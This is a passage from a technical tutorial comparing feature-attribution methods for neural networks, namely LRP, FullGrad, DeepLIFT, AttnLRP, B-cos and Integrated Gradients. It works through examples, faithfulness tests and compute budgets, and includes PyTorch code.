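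Some versions of LRP reassign the bias's share to the features. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do this. Dividing the bias's −1 equally between the two features gives (5.5, −0.5). Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives (14/3, 1/3), which happens to be the exact IG attribution. The two match only because the first unit is off at the baseline. With $b = 1$, the output is 7, but it is already 1 at the baseline. Leaving out the bias distributes all 7, as (22/3, −1/3), while IG distributes the change of 6, as (6, 0).

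### FullGrad: giving the biases a share

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, report the biases' shares alongside those of the features. Since a ReLU network is homogeneous of degree 1 in its features and biases together, Euler's equation gives

$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}.$$

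One gradient evaluation gives every term because the backward pass goes through all the units anyway. In the example, the shares of 6, 0 and −1 add up to the output of 5.

The method also covers networks with smooth activations by replacing each activation function with its tangent at the current $z$ and counting the tangent's intercept, $\sigma(z) - z\,\sigma'(z)$, as an implicit bias. For example, SiLU has output 0.73 and slope 0.93 at $z = 1$, so its implicit bias is −0.20. The averages that batch normalisation saves from training are also implicit biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. Summing only the network's bias parameters can therefore miss most of the biases' share.

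Completeness is weak evidence of quality here, because the biases receive whatever part of the output is not attributed to the features. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the outer constant receives the whole output of 1 and the feature receives 0. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer attributing output to the biases over choosing a baseline, but the features' attributions still fail sensitivity (a).

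Credit assigned to a bias is of very little use to someone who wants to know which field of an application raised an insurance premium, since no applicant can change a bias. It is more useful to a developer, who can compare the biases' share with the output. If the share is relatively large, Input×Gradient is far from accounting for the output, and it is worth computing IG instead.

The bias's share depends on the input, so it is not a fixed effect of the model. In the example, the bias receives −1 only because the input switches the first unit on. At (0.2, 0.1), the unit is off and the bias receives 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows how abruptly the share can change, using a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At $x = 9.9$, the feature and the bias both receive 0, while at $x = 10.1$, the feature receives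 10.1 and the bias −10, although the output is only 0.1.

The biases' total share equals the output minus the sum of Input×Gradient, so it depends only on the function. Each bias's share, however, depends on the implementation. For example, a network can add 5 to its output with one bias of 5 or with two biases of 10 and −5.

For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the shares into a picture called FullGrad. A convolution applies the same bias at every location, and each location corresponds to a small patch of the image, so each bias's shares form a map. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these maps and the Input×Gradient map, rescales each map to lie between 0 and 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, and adds them all together. The unprocessed shares are complete, but the resulting picture no longer adds up to the output, and a channel that hardly affected the output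 can look as bright as one that determined it.

Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that some such compromise is unavoidable. They prove that a list with one number per feature cannot in general both be complete and depend only on the weights and bias of the linear piece that contains the input. A linear piece has $n$ weights and a bias, or $n + 1$ numbers, but the list has only $n$. IG is complete, so its attributions change within a piece. In their example, the gradient on the diagonal is (1, 3) up to the point (1, 1) and (3, 1) beyond it. IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) but (10, 6) at (4, 4), so the more important feature changes although the gradient is the same at both points.

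This result, which they call counterintuitive, is to be expected from a method that accounts for the whole change from the baseline, because $x_2$ has the larger slope along two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5). The gradient is the better choice for someone who only wants to know how the output reacts to small changes at the input.

### DeepLIFT: average slopes in every layer

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids giving credit to biases by comparing the input with a baseline. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit's value changes. The backward pass then uses ratios of these changes, called multipliers, in place of slopes. For an activation function with one input, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives the average slope from the formula for one hidden layer. For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights, since the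 biases cancel in the subtraction. DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each route from a feature to the output, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's change to get its attribution. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the forward pass on the baseline can be reused for other inputs.

DeepLIFT uses these average slopes, so it equals IG on networks with one hidden layer. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, it gives the feature 0.1 at $x = 10.1$, without the jump. Shrikumar and colleagues also consider $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), where the gradient is zero and setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1. Input×Gradient and removing one feature at a time therefore both give (0, 0), while DeepLIFT and IG give (½, ½).

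With a second hidden layer, DeepLIFT can depart from IG. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1\big)$$

at (2, 1) with a zero baseline. The inner ReLU receives −1 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its output rises from 0 to 1 and its multiplier is ½. The outer ReLU also goes from −1 to 1 and has a multiplier of ½. DeepLIFT therefore gives $x_1$ the attribution $2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and $x_2$ the attribution $1 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

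On the IG path, the inner ReLU switches on halfway. The outer ReLU's input rises slowly until then and faster afterwards, so it becomes positive only at $\alpha = 2/3$. The gradient is (1, 1) on the last third of the path and zero before, which gives attributions of (2/3, 1/3). DeepLIFT gives a different result because it uses only the values at the two ends, as if the outer ReLU's input rose at a constant rate.

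| Method | Two hidden units, $b = -1$ | One ReLU inside another |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | (6, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Share of the biases in FullGrad | −1 | −2 |
| DeepLIFT | (14/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| IG | (14/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Output | 5 | 1 |

DeepLIFT's attributions also depend on how the network computes the function. The same $F$ can be written as

$$F(x_1, x_2) = p + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2 - p), \qquad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

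In this version $p$ is zero at both the baseline and the input, so its multiplier is 0. The other ReLU's input goes from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/3. DeepLIFT now gives (2/3, 1/3), which agrees with IG. The LRP rule that leaves out biases gives the same two conflicting answers.

The problem comes from units with several inputs that don't change in step, like the outer ReLU above. Sundararajan and colleagues blame the failure of the chain rule for finite differences, but the inequality they give as evidence is an equality if each quantity in it is a single number, because the change in the middle quantity cancels. They are right, though, that training could arrive at either version of a network, and a user would then see different attributions for the same predictions.

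Two other axioms fail along with implementation invariance. Subtracting the second version of $F$ from the first gives a network that always outputs zero and so depends on neither feature. DeepLIFT gives it attributions of (−1/6, 1/6) at (2, 1), which violates sensitivity (b). At (3, 3), it gives (0.1, −0.1), which also violates symmetry.

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, and therefore sensitivity (a), as long as the network doesn't multiply features together. Ancona and colleagues give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as a counterexample. At (2, 1) the output is 1, but using the ordinary derivative for the product gives each feature an attribution of 1, so the attributions sum to twice the output. IG gives (3/4, 1/4). They also found that DeepLIFT was usually close to IG on simple networks but failed on recurrent networks with gates, which multiply features. Attention also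 multiplies features, so DeepLIFT needs a further rule for transformers.

Shrikumar and colleagues also describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. For the nested ReLUs, (½, ½) is indeed the Shapley value. But for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Rescale rule agrees with IG rather than the Shapley value and gives all the attribution to the smaller feature. They consider this misleading and propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

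### Transformers: holding some factors constant

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the failure of Input×Gradient on transformers to two components. Layer normalisation passes on only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var})$ of the relevance it receives, where Var is the variance of its input. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the fraction is about one millionth. It is this small because layer normalisation is nearly homogeneous of degree 0, and Input×Gradient attributions sum to zero for a function of degree 0. Attention fails to preserve the total because a token affects the output both through its own value and through the attention weights.

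One substitute treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass. This makes the layers linear, and linear layers preserve the total attribution. In code, one detaches these terms from the gradient computation and computes Input×Gradient as usual. This takes one forward and one backward pass, and is often slightly faster than ordinary Input×Gradient because the backward pass computes less.

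For the earlier function $x_1/\lVert x \rVert$ at (3, 4), Input×Gradient gave (0.384, −0.384). Holding the norm constant at 5 turns the function into $x_1/5$, whose exact attributions are (0.6, 0). These add up to the output, but they leave out the effect of $x_2$, which lowers the original function when it rises.

In the same way, the rules replace a whole transformer with a simpler model that agrees with it at the current input. If the simpler model has no biases and its only nonlinearities are ReLUs, it is homogeneous of degree 1 and its attributions are exact. But every input has its own simpler model, and the attributions account for the output itself, not for its change from a chosen baseline.

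Ali and colleagues tested whether attributions add up to the model's output on a sentiment classifier and on a graph transformer that recognises digits. With their rules, the sum came close to the output, and they blame biases for the remaining gap. With Input×Gradient on the digits, the sum tended to fall when the output rose.

The backward pass also has to change at the activation functions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations by Ali and colleagues changed it only in the attention blocks and not in the feed-forward blocks. GELU at $z = 1$ has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08, so multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives 29% more than the output. GELU is $z$ times a factor between 0 and 1, and holding that factor constant in the backward pass, as LRP's rule for activation functions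 effectively does, removes the excess.

### Should attention weights receive credit?

A rule that treats attention weights as constants gives tokens no credit for their effect on those weights. Suppose attention takes a weighted average over two positions, one with value $v$ and score $q$, the other with value 0 and score 0. The output is $\sigma(q)\,v$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $q = 2$ and $v = 1$, the output is 0.881, and Ali and colleagues' rule assigns all of it to $v$, even though setting $q$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.5.

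AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, does assign credit to the weights. It differs from the earlier rules in two places:

- For a product of two factors, such as an attention weight and a value, each factor receives half the relevance.
- For the softmax, the score $z_i$ receives $z_i\,(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$, where $s_i$ is the attention weight and $R_i$ its relevance. This is the score multiplied by a linear approximation at the current input, and a hidden bias absorbs the rest.

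Achtibat and colleagues defend the hidden bias on the grounds that a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ even when every score is zero, so its inputs cannot account for all of its output. They also report that most earlier rules, which forced the softmax to preserve the total, could become numerically unstable. They keep the constant divisor for normalisation.

| Method | $q$ | $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
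| IG, zero baseline | 0.164 | 0.717 | 0.881 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.210 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
| Constant attention weights | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| AttnLRP | 0.105 | 0.440 | 0.545 |

In this example, AttnLRP gives exactly half of Input×Gradient. It divides the credit in nearly the same proportions as IG, but its hidden bias absorbs more than a third of the output. Holding the weights constant preserves the total but gets the proportions wrong.

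The constant-weight rule can therefore miss effects that a user is looking for. Ali and colleagues used their rule to examine how names affect a sentiment classifier, and found Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" among those that pushed predictions most towards positive. A name that changed the prediction by directing attention to another word would not appear in such a list, because the rule would credit the other word.

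Splitting products in half can make the attributions depend on how the network groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$, the attributions are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). The function is homogeneous of degree 3, so its exact IG attribution is Input×Gradient divided by 3, or (8, 8, 8).

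An experiment tested whether this matters beyond three numbers, using a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax. Such a model can multiply its matrices in either order without changing the result. AttnLRP's attributions for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, while IG's were identical. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, so they can't be reordered and the test does not apply directly.

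Treating one factor of a product as constant is no safer in principle. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), it assigns the whole output to whichever feature the network uses as the value, so the attribution is (1, 0) or (0, 1). This violates both implementation invariance and symmetry.

Experiments have not shown either approach to be better overall. Achtibat et al. report that AttnLRP does better in tests that remove tokens in order of importance. You et al. find that constant weights come closer to the effect of removing one token at a time in BERT, a language model from 2018.

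### Applying the rules in code

The following PyTorch functions replace the corresponding operations in a transformer. Their outputs are the same as before, and only the gradients change.

```python
import torch
from torch.nn.functional import scaled_dot_product_attention as sdpa

def rms_norm(x, weight, eps=1e-6):
    scale = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).rsqrt()
    return x * scale.detach() * weight

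def silu(x):
    return x * torch.sigmoid(x).detach()

def attention(q, k, v, **options):       # constant attention weights
    return sdpa(q.detach(), k.detach(), v, **options)

def product(a, b):                       # half the credit to each factor
    y = a * b
    return (y + y.detach()) / 2
```

Attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so detaching both makes the weights constant. This also works with fast attention software that never stores the weights. The last function is for gated feed-forward layers, where an ordinary gradient would count the product twice.

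After these replacements, one multiplies the token embeddings by their gradient and sums the products over each embedding. If memory is short, the software can discard intermediate values and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds a second forward pass.

Rewriting every layer by hand is tedious and error-prone. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the graph of operations that automatic differentiation software records during the forward pass. Its procedure, DynamicLRP, normally waits until an operation has received relevance from every later operation that uses its output before passing that relevance on. It needs a rule for each basic operation, but not for each architecture.

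Other recent work adds to the rules or puts them to new uses. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers have been missing positional attribution. In Ali and colleagues' check of the totals, the features were embeddings with the positions already added, so each token's attribution included the credit for its position. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies modified gradients to a forecasting model and averages the absolute attributions over many samples, as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. The two measures can rank features differently, because converting a feature from metres to millimetres leaves its attribution unchanged but divides its squared gradient by a million.

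For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also change the rule for linear layers to reduce noise. The new rule has a parameter $\gamma$, and they describe tuning it as crucial for accurate attributions. Two users who set $\gamma$ differently will get different attributions from the same model and image.

### B-cos networks: a linear map for every input

Holding factors constant turns a trained transformer into a linear map that is different for every input. B-cos networks have this form by design. Their basic unit has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and computes

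$$\big|\cos(x, w)\big|^{B-1}\; w^\top x ,$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and $B$ is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. The unit responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, so training pushes the weights to align with typical inputs. The cosine factor makes the unit nonlinear, so the network can do without ReLUs.

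If one holds the cosine factors constant, a stack of such units without biases becomes a single matrix $W(x)$, and the output is exactly $W(x)\,x$. Multiplying each feature by its entry in a class's row of $W(x)$ gives attributions that add up to that class's output. Computing them takes one forward pass and one backward pass with the cosines detached.

These attributions are complete, but they generally differ from IG. For example, a unit with $w = (1, 0)$ and $B = 2$ at the input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of $0.6 \cdot 3 = 1.8$. Treating the cosine as constant gives the attributions (1.8, 0).

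The cosine doesn't change when the input is scaled, so the unit is homogeneous of degree 1, and so is a stack of them. Input×Gradient is therefore exact with a zero baseline. For the single unit it gives (2.952, −1.152), which also adds up to 1.8. The second value is negative because a larger $x_2$ turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output. So a pure B-cos network has two complete attributions for the same computation, and the user has to decide whether a feature's effect on the alignment should count.

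### The substitutes compared

The table assumes that $\varepsilon$ in the LRP rules is negligible. "All six" refers to the axioms introduced with IG.

| Method | Forward + backward passes | Attributions add up to | Axioms kept | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1 + 1 | no fixed total | sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry | a gradient |
| Basic LRP | 1 + 1 | output minus the biases' shares | as Input×Gradient on ReLU networks | ReLU, or other activations that are zero at zero |
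| Full-gradients | 1 + 1 | output, counting the biases' shares | as Input×Gradient for the features | access to every unit |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 + 1 | change from the baseline | completeness, sensitivity (a), linearity | no products of features |
| Constant attention weights and divisors | 1 + 1 | output minus the biases' shares | linearity | changes to the backward pass |
| AttnLRP | 1 + 1 | output minus the shares of biases and softmax | linearity | changes to the backward pass |
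| B-cos, constant cosines | 1 + 1 | output | completeness, sensitivity (a), linearity | a network trained in this form, zero baseline |
| B-cos, ordinary gradient | 1 + 1 | output | all six | the same, without biases or ordinary normalisation |

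## Attribution quality against computation time

A computed attribution can be poor because it is far from the exact integral or because the exact integral itself describes the model badly. More gradient evaluations only reduce the error in approximating the integral.

For the earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5, 1), the exact IG attribution is (0, 1), although setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. The attribution of 0 for $x_1$ would mislead someone who wants to know which features are necessary for the output. Computing 1,000 gradients would give the same attribution.

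Checking the completeness gap and repeating the calculation with twice as many points both reveal numerical error. Researchers have no agreed measure of how well the exact integral describes a model, so they mostly rely on faithfulness tests.

### How faithfulness tests work

A faithfulness test ranks the features by attribution, removes or keeps the highest-ranked ones, and measures how the model's output changes. A deletion test removes features in order of importance, so the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The score is usually the average output over the steps. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get DiffID in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. For IG on the image classifier ResNet18,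 the insertion score was 0.256 and the deletion score was 0.097, so DiffID was 0.159.

These tests use only the order of the features, so the score stays the same if every attribution is 20% too large. This is why Feng and colleagues could find almost no difference between exact and numerical IG in such tests.

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what random attributions would achieve. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each attribution with random ones of the same size. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. If one keeps only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72. These two words therefore retain

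$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 79\%$$

of the signal. The test then keeps 50 random sets of two words instead. If the chosen words retain more than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. Random attributions would win about half the time.

The following code computes a win rate for one input. `F` returns the model's score for a single input, and `fill` holds the values that replace removed features. The code doesn't divide by the full signal because doing so wouldn't change which set wins.

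```python
import torch

def win_rate(F, x, fill, attr, keep=0.2, trials=50):
    n = attr.numel()
    k = max(1, round(keep * n))

    def score(kept):
        mask = torch.zeros(n, dtype=torch.bool, device=x.device)
        mask[kept] = True
        return F(torch.where(mask.view_as(x), x, fill)).item()

    with torch.no_grad():
        chosen = score(attr.flatten().topk(k).indices)
        rand = [score(torch.randperm(n)[:k]) for _ in range(trials)]
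    return sum(chosen > r for r in rand) / trials
```

This takes 51 forward passes, about as much computation as 17 to 25 gradient evaluations, so it makes sense to run it on a sample of inputs.

### How masking can mislead

The result depends on what replaces the removed features. In the film example, Basu and Chakraborty also replace the other words with words from unrelated reviews, which gives "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability is then 0.61 instead of 0.72, and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the attribution is the same. Neither text resembles the training data, so the change in output reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. On GPT-2, an older language model, gradient attributions had a win rate of 52.8% when the test deleted words, but 22.0% when it replaced them with a token for unknown words.

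For images, the shape of the mask can reveal what the image shows. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, a network may recognise the bird from the hole. A test called ROAD fills the hole to make its shape harder to see. Another test, ROAR, trains a new network on the masked images, so that its training data includes masking. However, the new network may use different features from the network that the attribution is supposed to explain.

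Some tests use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order, which introduces another problem. A soft test rescales the attributions to scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and keeps each word with probability $s_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's output probabilities for the original and the masked text, and $\Delta_0$ the same distance for an empty text. The sufficiency score is

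$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}\right),$$

so it is high if the kept words preserve the prediction. The comprehensiveness score removes each word with probability $s_i$ instead, and equals $\Delta/\Delta_0$. It is high if the prediction changes a lot, and can exceed 1 if the masked text changes it more than an empty text does.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a method can do well in a faithfulness evaluation simply by giving high scores to many words. On film reviews, random scores had a higher sufficiency than IG (0.132 against 0.089), but they kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for IG.

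Their correction replaces each $s_i$ with $s_i^\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, the scores 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and reports the area under the resulting curve. This makes the comparison fairer, but the masked texts are still unusual inputs.

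### One pass against 128 on AlexNet

Hesse and colleagues compared several attribution methods on an ordinary AlexNet and on one without biases, using blurred pixels as the replacement. They used four scores:

- Keep positive: the logit when the test keeps the pixels with the most positive attributions. Higher is better.
- Keep negative: the logit when it keeps the pixels with the most negative attributions. Lower is better.
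- Keep absolute: the accuracy when it keeps the pixels with the largest absolute attributions. Higher is better.
- Remove absolute: the accuracy when it removes those pixels. Lower is better.

| Network | Method | Gradient evaluations | Keep positive | Keep negative | Keep absolute | Remove absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | IG | 128 | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| With biases | Expected Gradients | 1 | 4.92 | 2.97 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
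| With biases | Gradient | 1 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| With biases | Random | 0 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
| Without biases | IG | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Without biases | Input×Gradient | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Without biases | Expected Gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Without biases | Gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Without biases | Random | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

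On the network without biases, Input×Gradient matches IG, as expected. The 0.04 difference in the keep-absolute score comes from IG's numerical error.

The plain gradient scores about as badly as random attributions on the keep-positive test. Its sign shows how the logit would react to a brighter pixel, not whether the pixel's current value raised the logit. But on the network without biases, the gradient has a better remove-absolute score than exact IG, so a single test is not enough to rank the methods. The comparison also leaves out Input×Gradient on the ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much attribution quality a user would lose there by using one pass instead of 128.

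IG on the ordinary network scores better on all four measures than the one-pass formula on the network without biases. This doesn't mean its attributions describe their network better. Doubling the final layer's weights would double both logit scores without changing any predicted class, so the logits of two separately trained networks may be on different scales. The accuracy scores also depend on how well each network recognises partly blurred images in general.

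Subtracting the random scores removes some of these differences, but the ordinary network still scores higher. Its keep-absolute score is 11.1 points above random, compared with 8.3 for the other network. This gap could also mean that the ordinary network relies on fewer pixels, so keeping a small number of them preserves more of its predictions. The scores are therefore weak evidence for choosing between networks, though they are useful for choosing a method for a given network.

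### More points or a different path

Kim and colleagues do compare Input×Gradient with IG on ordinary image classifiers. They also propose a different path, Spectral IG. It splits the difference between the photograph and a black image into simple patterns using the singular value decomposition, and introduces the largest patterns first:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

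Each $u_i v_i^\top$ is a pattern made from one column and one row of numbers, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. The factor $\phi_i$ rises from 0 to 1 along the path and starts rising earlier for larger patterns, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. An overlap parameter, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.4, determines how many patterns grow at once. Setting it to 1 gives the straight line of ordinary IG.

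The table gives DiffID scores on ImageNet photographs. Guided IG and SAMP also change the path, and SAMP searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few features.

| Method | Points on the path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1 | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| IG | 200 | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 200 | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| SAMP | about 2,040 | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
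| Spectral IG | 200 | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Using 200 gradient evaluations instead of one raises DiffID by about 0.05 on each network. Changing the path raises it by another 0.13 to 0.19 with the same number of gradient evaluations. On ResNet18, IG took 1.05 seconds per image and Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds on an NVIDIA B200 graphics card processing one image at a time. SAMP took about 12 seconds and scored lower.

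The baseline also affects attribution quality. In a separate test on ResNet18 with 500 images, IG had a DiffID of 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Changing the baseline improved the score more than 199 additional gradient evaluations did.

A higher DiffID may partly reflect the test itself, because removing a connected region hides an object more effectively than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Smooth attribution maps can therefore have an advantage even if the model uses the scattered pixels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't prove faithfulness. They also ran ROAR, ROAD and a test of whether the attributions fall on the object. Spectral IG did well on these too, but the last test only shows whether the map looks right to a person.

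The advantage did not hold in every test. With ResNet18, other methods had a higher DiffID on photographs of pets and flowers. In a small test on text, Spectral IG came close to ordinary IG only when the overlap was large, and a large overlap makes the two paths nearly the same.

### Timings and scores for language models

Huang and Chan timed attributions for the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it classified film reviews as positive or negative. On one graphics card, Input×Gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, DeepLIFT took 0.95 and IG took 6.45. On Mistral-7B, a similar model, the three methods took 0.80, 1.35 and 9.05 seconds. IG used only 16 points, and it took about 10 times as long as Input×Gradient rather than 16 times because it processed eight points at a time.

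They also tested the attributions on five datasets, three for classification and two for writing longer answers. The table gives average scores under their corrected soft test, and higher is always better. The rows with fixed attention were computed with the attention weights from the original text, so masking a word removes its content but doesn't redirect the model's attention.

| Model and setting | Score | Random | Input×Gradient | DeepLIFT | IG |
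|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, first version of the paper | sufficiency | 0.379 | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.331 |
| Llama-8B, first version of the paper | comprehensiveness | 1.078 | 0.974 | 0.906 | 0.872 |
| Llama-8B, fixed attention | sufficiency | 0.482 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.571 |
| Llama-8B, fixed attention | comprehensiveness | 0.466 | 0.523 | 0.526 | 0.511 |
| Llama-70B | sufficiency | 0.510 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.601 |
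| Llama-70B | comprehensiveness | 0.377 | 0.372 | 0.370 | 0.366 |

The first version, from January 2026, used three random maskings per setting, and all three methods scored below random attributions on both measures. The revised paper uses 15 maskings and describes random attributions as performing poorly, so the early result is weak evidence that gradient methods are useless on this model.

On Llama-70B, Input×Gradient has lower comprehensiveness than random attributions on all three classification datasets, including the sentiment dataset SST-2 (0.266 compared with 0.308). Its sufficiency is lower than random on only one of the five datasets, the IMDb film reviews (0.698 compared with 0.707). On Llama-8B with fixed attention, it beats random attributions on average on both measures. Whether Input×Gradient beats random attributions therefore depends on the model, the task and the masking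 method.

IG has no clear advantage over Input×Gradient anywhere in the table, despite taking 10 times as long. But with 16 points, IG may be far from the exact integral. Wang and Atanasova found that the completeness gap for Llama only levelled off at about 500 points. The scores therefore show that using 16 points was not worth the extra time in these tests, but not whether IG would do better if computed accurately.

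### When gradients do worse than random words

Basu and Chakraborty computed win rates for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, keeping the top 20% of tokens. When they deleted the other tokens, gradient-based attributions won less than half the time in 14 of the 28 model-task combinations, compared with 4 for attributions based on attention weights.

Many of these 14 rates are too close to 50% to be clearly worse than chance. One is 49.6%, and only two are below 40%. But some individual failures are obvious. In four short film reviews, the gradient on Llama-3.1-8B ranked words like "a" above adjectives like "gorgeous", and the win rate was 0%. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the same method and model had a win rate of 97.2%.

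Rewording the prompt's instructions can also reverse the result. On this sentence task, the gradient's win rate on GPT-2 was 14.7% with one wording and 68.6% with another.

The choice of replacement can also change which method scores higher. With Llama-3.2-3B on the sentence task, attention won 86.4% of comparisons and the gradient 83.7% when the test deleted tokens. When the test replaced them with tokens from other examples, attention fell to 42.6% and the gradient stayed at 83.4%. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend masking in at least two ways and treating disagreement between the results as uncertainty about the attribution.

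IG was left out of the tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory. It was tested on BERT, but random comparisons did not clearly favour it. On short reviews, the words selected by IG retained more of the signal than those selected by the gradient (0.49 compared with 0.39), but on long reviews they retained much less (0.15 compared with 0.52).

On the sentence task, Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between an attribution's win rate and its overlap with the words that people had marked as important. An attribution that looks sensible to a reader may therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses.

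### A budget for 10,000 inputs

Suppose someone wants to explain Llama-8B's classifications of 10,000 film reviews. The table uses Huang and Chan's timings and assumes that the time for IG is proportional to the number of points.

| Method | Seconds per review | Time for 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.63 | 1.8 hours |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 2.6 hours |
| IG, 16 points | 6.45 | 18 hours |
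| IG, 50 points | about 20 | 2.3 days |
| IG, 500 points | about 200 | 23 days |

These times are for one-word answers on a single graphics card. Attributing each token of a 50-token answer separately would take roughly 50 times as long.

Twenty-three days is a lot of computation for a benefit nobody has demonstrated on this task. A sensible compromise is to compute Input×Gradient on the full set of reviews and IG with 500 points on only 100 of them, which takes 5.6 hours. Comparing the two methods on those 100 reviews shows how much they differ on this model before anyone commits to the longer calculation.

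The choice is easier for small image classifiers. At Kim and colleagues' speed, attributing 10,000 images on ResNet18 takes 2.9 hours with 200-point IG, 3.4 hours with Spectral IG, and about 33 hours with SAMP.

### Choosing a method

1. Choose the output and a baseline that represents the absence of the features in the application at hand. Decide whether the attributions have to be accurate to, say, 5%, or whether only the ranking matters.
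2. Test whether the model is homogeneous about this baseline. If it is, one gradient evaluation gives the exact attribution, and no numerical tolerance is necessary.
3. If the model is a polynomial or has a single hidden layer, use the exact formula for that type of model. For a small ReLU network, cut the path into pieces if the exact numbers justify the computation.
4. For any other model, compute numerical IG on about 100 inputs. Double the number of points until the completeness gap and the change in the attributions are both within the tolerance.
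5. Compare these attributions with random ones, using two ways of masking. If they don't win clearly, try another baseline or method, because additional points will not help.
6. Multiply the time per input by the number of inputs. If the total is affordable, run numerical IG on all of them.
7. If it is not, compute a one-pass substitute on the same 100 inputs. Use it for the rest if it agrees with IG within the tolerance, or if the rankings agree and only the ranking matters.
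8. If the substitute differs too much, explain fewer inputs or train a model for which an exact formula holds.

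## Training a model on its own attributions

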